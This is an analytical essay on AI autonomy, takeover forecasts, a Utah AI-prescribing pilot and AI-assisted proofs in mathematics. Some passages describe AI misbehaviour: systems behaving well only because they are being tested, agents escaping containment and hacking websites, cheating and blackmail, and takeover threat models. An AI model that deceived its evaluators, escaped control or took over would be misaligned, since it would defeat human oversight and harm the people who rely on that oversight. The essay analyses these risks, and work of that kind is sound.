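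The two sides disagree less about the automation of AI research than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project's model has no such moment either. Its curve is continuous but gets very steep, which the group compares to the face of Mount Everest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the curve might flatten, citing a study of more than a billion citations in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project agrees that this could happen to AI research but doesn't expect it to.

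**The limits of intelligence.** The group answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale by citing a tongue-in-cheek paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. The group also sees no reason why the limits of forecasting or persuasion should happen to fall at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did. Still, the group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that its true limit could be anywhere, including the level people have already reached.

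**Control without alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor compare the misuse of AI to phishing, which email filters prevent better than restrictions on writing emails would. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity more time. But it doubts they would work against a far more capable adversary. An ordinary company can rely on good passwords, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure its staff are not working for the enemy, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

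Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone gives it consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail there. But the group points out that xAI's chatbot Grok was running on one of the world's most influential websites when it declared itself "MechaHitler", and that it was soon back online. Tests in low-stakes settings catch incompetence, but they may also miss a system that behaves well because it is being tested.

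**Speculative risks.** Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative by this definition, but catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative risk they discuss. They consider estimates of its probability too poorly grounded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war are hardly better grounded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also points out that in early 2020 some people thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

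The group is right that not knowing whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, by funding research that reduces the uncertainty and by building resilience, meaning the ability to cope with whatever happens.

**Distant risks.** The essay does not say what will follow the world it describes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project guesses that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind, and replies that people today wish their predecessors had started working on climate change and antibiotic resistance earlier. The two sides want many of the same things, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan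 and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing the kind of gradual handover that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults there. A patient uploads photographs and answers medical questions, and the system chooses from treatments that experts approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

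*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions instead of patients and ends the second stage at the 500th prescription.

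The state's account is stricter in some respects and looser in others. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move on only when the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require it to block the prescription or call in a person. The final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. Whichever version is right, people will check fewer prescriptions, and check them later. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that oversight would become less rigorous after the second stage.

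If an AI makes a serious error with probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no serious errors in 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and seeing none in 500 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. Fadul says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases resemble the live ones.

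A 10% audit has a similar limit. It will miss a single bad prescription nine times out of ten. If a fault affects 22 prescriptions, the audit has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.9^22 is about 0.9. So it can find common faults but usually misses rare ones. That may be reasonable for acne cream, where a mistake is usually easy to undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise a system whose first serious mistake was irreversible.

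Narayanan and Kapoor could cite Utah as an example of people keeping control as AI improves. Utah is removing checks in steps, and the state says pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". After a severe adverse event, the system returns to full physician review. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, and companies must have malpractice cover or insure themselves.

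An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, also supports this case. Before the pilot began, the company's data showed the AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). After five months of real use, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the second comes from a small sample. But a physician was still checking every renewal, so the disagreements were found before patients got the drugs. The state has also made it harder for Doctronic to advance, by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medications instead of 250 in total.

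**How the AI Futures Project could claim it.** One willing state was enough to start AI prescribing. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Less than six months later, Utah expanded from renewals to new prescriptions. The three newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Fadul hopes to extend Nolla's service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza.

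The board's objection had some effect. The state says the board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and Fadul's wishes are not yet policy. Outside opinion is split. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quoted Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen calling the Doctronic pilot "a dangerous first step", while Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, saw no major concern. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, in which case it might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

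Nolla's AI can produce a prescription without a doctor, but a rule requires one to be involved. The rule is designed to be relaxed in stages. In the last stage, a physician will be legally responsible for prescriptions that no physician has read. Liability will then give the company a strong reason to keep the system accurate, but nobody will be able to stop a particular prescription before it reaches the patient.

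### What would count against this position

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if organisations removed human checks from high-stakes work before they had good evidence that the AI was reliable. Fast adoption alone wouldn't show that this was happening, because the evidence might accumulate quickly too.

In Utah, that would mean letting Nolla advance after it missed the 95% threshold, or treating success with acne cream as grounds for trusting AI with riskier drugs. A serious error that did not bring back full review would also count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Another company in Utah, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, and physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards. If later companies got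 easier terms for equally risky drugs, without better data, competition would be weakening the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

People can also stop paying attention while the checks formally remain in place. If physicians begin to agree with an AI 99% of the time, the AI may have improved, or the physicians may be approving prescriptions without reading them. A regulator could find out which by adding deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many the physicians catch.

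Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be hardest to defend if AI companies let AI run their research and stopped checking its work because checking slowed them down. Caution in hospitals would then do little to keep people in control, since AI companies don't need a medical board's permission to use AI this way and have no patients who might sue.

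## The case that dependence on people is temporary

People who take extinction scenarios seriously can accept nearly everything the critics say about today's AI, because they are warning about later systems. The amount of human help AI needs now shows only how far its development has progressed. Even if current systems pose no extinction risk, whether to start preparing depends on how quickly AI's need for help is falling and how long the preparations would take.

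Those who argue that AI's dependence on people is temporary make three claims: AI needs people for less and less of its work, competition rewards companies for removing the slow human steps that remain, and anyone who waits for AI to become fully independent before acting will act too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument about what would happen once AI no longer needed people.

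### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they both helped write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the reasoning more briefly, in four main steps.

1. AI progress doesn't stop at the human level.
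2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Bensinger and colleagues support the first step with the example of the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest.

The claim about wrong goals depends on how companies make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's behaviour scores well, but nobody writes in a goal, and many different sets of preferences could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who enjoy ice cream. That would have been hard to predict from the selection criterion alone. They think a mature AI's preferences will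 be just as hard to predict, and that people would die as a side effect of whatever it was pursuing.

None of these steps relies on how much help AI needs in 2026, so the critics' evidence about dependence doesn't count against them. But the argument doesn't include a date either. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

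According to a Lawfare review, the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Trends in how much AI needs people can help answer only the third.

### The shrinking share of human work

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collected the public evidence for the trend in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he says he reluctantly concluded that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

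His main measure comes from METR, which estimates how long a task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models managed tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in about four years, or one doubling every four or five months, which is faster than the seven-month average since 2019 in the *International AI Safety Report*. But a system that fails half the time still needs somebody to notice when it has failed, so these task lengths overstate how long anyone could safely leave it alone.

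Clark also looks at the separate skills that AI research requires. In one test, a system must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its published code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. AI did less well at improving small models through further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, while the versions that companies' own researchers had trained scored 51%.

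These tests don't require great insight, and Clark doubted in May that AI could yet come up with radical new ideas. He argues that it may not need to, because most progress in his field comes from making a system bigger, finding what breaks, fixing it and making it bigger again. If he is right, an uncreative AI could still improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one. His doubt has since become harder to defend, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in the autumn.

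People supplied the goal and the way of scoring success for all of Clark's tests. The same is true of an experiment in which Anthropic's agents beat a human baseline on an alignment research problem, where a researcher first gave them a direction to explore. His evidence is therefore strong that AI needs less help carrying out research, but weaker that it needs less human direction. A company could automate most of the hours its researchers work and still depend on a few people to decide what is worth trying.

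### What competition rewards

Clark expects companies to try to automate those remaining hours because they are already paying to do so. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. Outside the AI industry, he foresees firms that own or rent a lot of computing power and employ few people. Some of them might eventually be run by AI and trade mostly with each other.

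The incentive gets stronger as AI gets faster. Clark mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose that people's steps took a share h of the original time and that AI now does everything else s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If AI is 100 times faster than people but people still do half the work, the process runs only about twice as fast as before. If people do 10% of the work, it runs about 9 times as fast, and if they do 5%, about 17 times. Cutting the human share from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the speed, while cutting it from 50% to 45% increases the speed by only about a tenth. The last human steps to go are likely to include reading results and approving actions, so the pressure to remove people is greatest where their remaining job is oversight.

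This pressure is real but not irresistible. Checks that catch expensive mistakes pay for themselves, and the law can require a person even when a company would rather not pay for one, as Utah does for AI prescriptions. But AI companies' fear of one another adds to the pressure.

Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, described that fear in November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries that if a company slowed down for safety, a thief could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough. But he also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic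 agreed on one, which suggests that competition doesn't force them to continue.

Krueger, a safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks that humanity could go extinct gradually as well as through a sudden takeover (Krueger, 2026). He and his colleagues call the gradual route gradual disempowerment. People hand over one function after another to AI because it does each better or more cheaply. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, that reason disappears, even if no AI system ever breaks a rule.

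### Why a warning could come too late

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas about alignment and correct mistakes before that point, but the ideas have to work by the time it arrives, because a superintelligence that tried to kill us would succeed. A critic who waits to worry until AI can manage entirely without people may not start until AI is already powerful enough to kill everyone.

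The longer a response takes, the earlier the warning must come. Christiano estimates that fixing the companies' security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. If the length of task that AI can do alone doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year; at Clark's faster pace, it grows about sixfold. People who need a year to respond would therefore have to start when that length was between a third and a sixth of the dangerous level, while AI still looked reassuringly dependent on people.

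They might also miss the moment. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that the companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Clark argues that small faults could matter more once AI trains its own successors, because they compound. If a method keeps a system aligned 99.9% of the time in each generation, the chance that it is still aligned is about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody finds and repairs a fault along the way, which people could do if they were still checking each generation.

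The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that many sceptics have already ignored the warning signs they chose. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), published a week after Coxon's resignation, he recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues used to say a superintelligence would not emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and worked together to hack websites, and when AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics.

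Both things then happened in 2026. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people treat AI's latest achievement as unsurprising and say they will pay attention when it achieves the next one. As a test, he asks whether, if someone had sent him the news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a runaway acceleration, and he thinks he would have.

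Aaronson doesn't name the colleagues who moved the test, but at least one sceptic is on record as having been too confident. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Changing a test isn't always dishonest, however. Anyone who had thought that chess required general intelligence could reasonably decide that it didn't when Deep Blue won, and Marcus's comparison suggests doing the same with famous theorems. It is fair to ask people who set a test to say in advance what a result would show, and to accept that conclusion when the result arrives.

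Aaronson also overstates his case when he says that nobody has to believe in extrapolations any more, "only in the front-page news". The news shows that AI can do things sceptics once treated as distant, but the claim that AI will take over is still a prediction.

### What the forecasts measure

People often mean different events when they discuss AI "timelines". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six: AI reaches some capability, it has some effect on the physical world, people lose the ability to change course, AI takes over AI research, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. Years could pass between any two.

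*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the *AI 2027* team on 10 November, made the most dramatic revision of the autumn. It forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The whole group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, mainly because METR reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

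The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It surveyed a standing panel between 20 April and 11 May about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

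| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor without people | About 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
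| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" within a year |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if developers don't slow down |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
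| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |

None of these is a forecast of extinction. Much of the gap of more than twenty years between the dates in the table comes from differing definitions. A superhuman AI researcher would not meet the panel's definition if AI were still poor at accounting. The panel also counts only commercial products, which excludes any system a company keeps for its own use, however capable, including the kind at the centre of most takeover scenarios.

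The forecasts also depend on their conditions. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median moves to around 2057. This is roughly when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), given that the experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065. Lifland and colleagues assume in their 2027 forecast that nobody deliberately slows down, though they hope somebody will.

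Christiano's own estimates also rest on different assumptions. His one in three chance of superintelligence assumes no slowdown, while his 10% chance of takeover allows for one, so dividing the second by the first does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would take over. He puts the risk at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can.

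The date of a forecast also matters, and the panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasters still disagree after these corrections. Mowshowitz uses the same definition as Lifland and colleagues and estimates a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that he expected full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job in about 2033. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind has a median of 2040 for full automation.

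### Whether the trend will continue

Erdil explained his later date in a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether recursive self-improvement could produce about ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of computers. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance within three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo gives it over 50%.

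There are other reasons to expect a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests that the available training data may make it easier for AI to reach the human level than to pass it. An AI that beats experts in a contest may also be far better than them at some skills and hopeless at others, so it would have to fix many weaknesses before it matched a genius. This challenges Bensinger and colleagues' use of Go, a game with fixed rules in which a program can generate endless practice by playing itself.

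Lifland and colleagues used several methods for their forecast, and most of the answers fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods extend a recent trend, and several rely on the same METR report or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. An error in those inputs would shift many of the answers together. Their model also failed its latest test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied for November. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they had already conceded that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

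People who predicted that AI progress would slow have mostly been wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

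This record is a good reason not to assume a slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden leap. Todd found that leaders of AI companies had usually been a little too optimistic. A forecaster who extends a steady trend can be right for years without learning anything about what happens when AI research no longer needs people, because that hasn't happened before.

### Can anything prove the warnings wrong?

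Erdil made a more fundamental objection in November 2025 with Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If an AI behaves badly, they treat that as a sign of alien drives. If it behaves well, they reply that companies trained it to seem friendly and that its behaviour reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without particular evidence.

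They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes that contain very little of what the brain will learn. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so its results should be more predictable. Similarly, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. And they doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that people can switch off and AI that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. If AI spends a long time at a similar level of power, people will be able to find faults and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

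Part of this criticism fails. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if a future system logically implies certain risks, the absence of those risks today doesn't refute the argument. Another commenter pointed out that preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a person who became superintelligent might be a disaster too. This weakens Barnett and colleagues' point that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as cheating and blackmail, is distinctly human. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also behaved in recognisably human ways.

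The charge is also wrong about the forecasts, as opposed to the theory of misalignment. *AI 2027* made dated, numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress in 2025 had been slower than forecast, at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group has also changed its dates in response to evidence. In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Clark has gone further and said that if no model can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the present approach has some fundamental deficiency.

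The charge does succeed against the step from capable AI to lethal AI. Coding test scores don't show what a superintelligence would pursue, and if a misaligned system would behave well while it was weak, good behaviour can't distinguish it from an aligned one. That may describe the problem correctly, but it doesn't justify near certainty about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares would make their theory easier to test if they said which behaviour, in systems stronger than today's but still controllable, would lower their estimate.

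Barnett and colleagues' best point is that people can learn from intermediate systems, but this depends on how long the intermediate stage lasts. If it takes decades, engineers can proceed as they did with cars and planes. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within a year, they will have time for very few rounds of correction. Erdil himself now allows a 10% to 20% chance that something like this will begin within three years. He still thinks it is too early to pause. But Patel, who had expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate, found they agreed that even a 10% chance was high enough for the world to need a plan.

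## How much people contributed to AI's mathematical results

Aaronson counts AI's 2026 solutions to famous math problems among the warning signs that have already appeared, while Marcus thinks the most famous of these solutions shows how much AI still needs an expert. Mathematics is a good field for testing these views because finding an answer and checking it are separate jobs. Many of the year's results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

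The table compares six results from the second half of the year by who directed, carried out and checked the work.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the approach | Who did the work | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (August) | An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician | Mostly Claude | About 60 Claude agents | Other Claude agents, mathematicians inside and outside Anthropic, Lean |
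| Navier–Stokes singularity (September) | OpenAI, from a famous list | In dispute | OpenAI's AI | Lean, but the Lean proof differs from the written one |
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (September) | Anthropic | Mathematicians, in the 1990s | Dozens of agents under one researcher | Lean |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | OpenAI | Mostly the model | The model | Proof code for about 45% of the papers |
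| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Claude and Alpöge | Lean, several independent checkers, and experts who vetted the statement |
| Invariant subspace counterexample (December) | Anthropic | An internal Anthropic model | The same model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum

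ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the extended function, apart from some whose positions are easy to find, have real part 1/2. On a graph of the complex numbers, they lie on one vertical line. The zeros encode how the primes are distributed. If they all lie on the line, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, that gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

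Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. His timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts on 6 October, when OpenAI published a mathematical device called the Stepanov determinant in a large release of AI-generated results. It ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. Marcus and others describe months of guidance, and Alpöge does say that he and Claude had worked together for months, but the steps he lists for this proof took 41 days.

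The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The basic idea is short. Suppose that a polynomial of degree D is zero at N points, and that it vanishes m times over at each of them, as (x − 2)³ vanishes three times over at x = 2. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so

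mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

A greater multiplicity m gives a tighter limit on N. This is hard to apply to ordinary whole numbers because multiplicity has no obvious meaning there. Alpöge compares finding it to differentiating a whole number.

By Alpöge's account, he first had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided it to the corresponding real setting. This led them to try a chain of *theta lifts*, a standard way of converting one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that there were tens of such moments and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

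Maier credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain. The passage Mowshowitz quotes is more careful, crediting Claude with the length and describing the chain as something the toy setting led "us" to examine. In both accounts, Alpöge chose the problem and the early approach. Claude did the technical work and supplied at least some of the decisive ideas, so it was more than a tool but not the sole author.

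Alpöge published the proof as Lean code, which a computer can check, rather than as a conventional paper. The code fills 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and, by volunteers' count, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) suggests that this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total. Claude had also drafted a prose version with Alpöge that ran past 250,000 pages, but he chose not to publish it, and he admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

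A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is exactly that statement, with no quiet changes to the definitions.
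4. Every step is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people had written independently.

Only the first of these needed much human judgment, and it concerned a short definition that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. Programs did nearly everything else, and AI helped to run them. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein also used it for those in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude ran the checkers but did not decide whether the steps were valid, so these checks are less circular than they sound. In Rubinstein's run, an independent kernel examined 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

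Alpöge had expected others to simplify the argument drastically, and the first big reduction took five days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/220 of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein found that it proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

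Marcus thinks Claude could not have done it alone, "as far as I can tell". He quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus also points to the easily overlooked help from Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people wrote over several years.

Alpöge's account confirms that he guided Claude and that the guidance mattered. It can't show that the guidance was necessary, because he didn't also try leaving Claude to work alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says only that the result, unlike other recent ones, "seems to have required" its expert. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) says Alpöge has been better than perhaps any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much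 of that comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. The post first compared Alpöge to someone who found the right book in an infinite library, then withdrew the comparison because it made him sound too passive.

Whether a system needs an expert also depends on how much computing it can use. Suppose each stage of a search for a proof offers ten plausible directions. A mathematician who picks the right one at the first three stages makes the remaining search 1,000 times smaller. If the computing budget is fixed, that mathematician may be indispensable despite doing a tiny share of the work. A system with 1,000 times the budget, or with slightly better judgment about where to look, could manage without the mathematician. Marcus may therefore be right about Claude in November 2026, even if spending more on computing could remove the dependence he describes.

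### An attempt without an expert

Three months earlier, Anthropic had run something close to the missing experiment. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of Claude that each worked on a written brief. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

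Anthropic says that Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model and mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". But according to the resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, Sumner posed the problem and "guided the investigation". A more useful description than either is Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude rewrote from the logs of the run without human editing.

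In that account, three of the first thirteen approaches grew from Sumner's mathematical suggestions, and all three failed or only reproduced known results. His other messages contributed more. Claude began by telling him that nothing from an earlier attempt amounted to a partial proof, and that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". He pressed it to try anyway. About 21 hours in, after almost everything had failed, he asked for more ideas. Claude proposed seven, one of which led to a proof that at least half the zeros lie on the line. He then told it to push for two thirds, a target Claude had already guessed when he asked.

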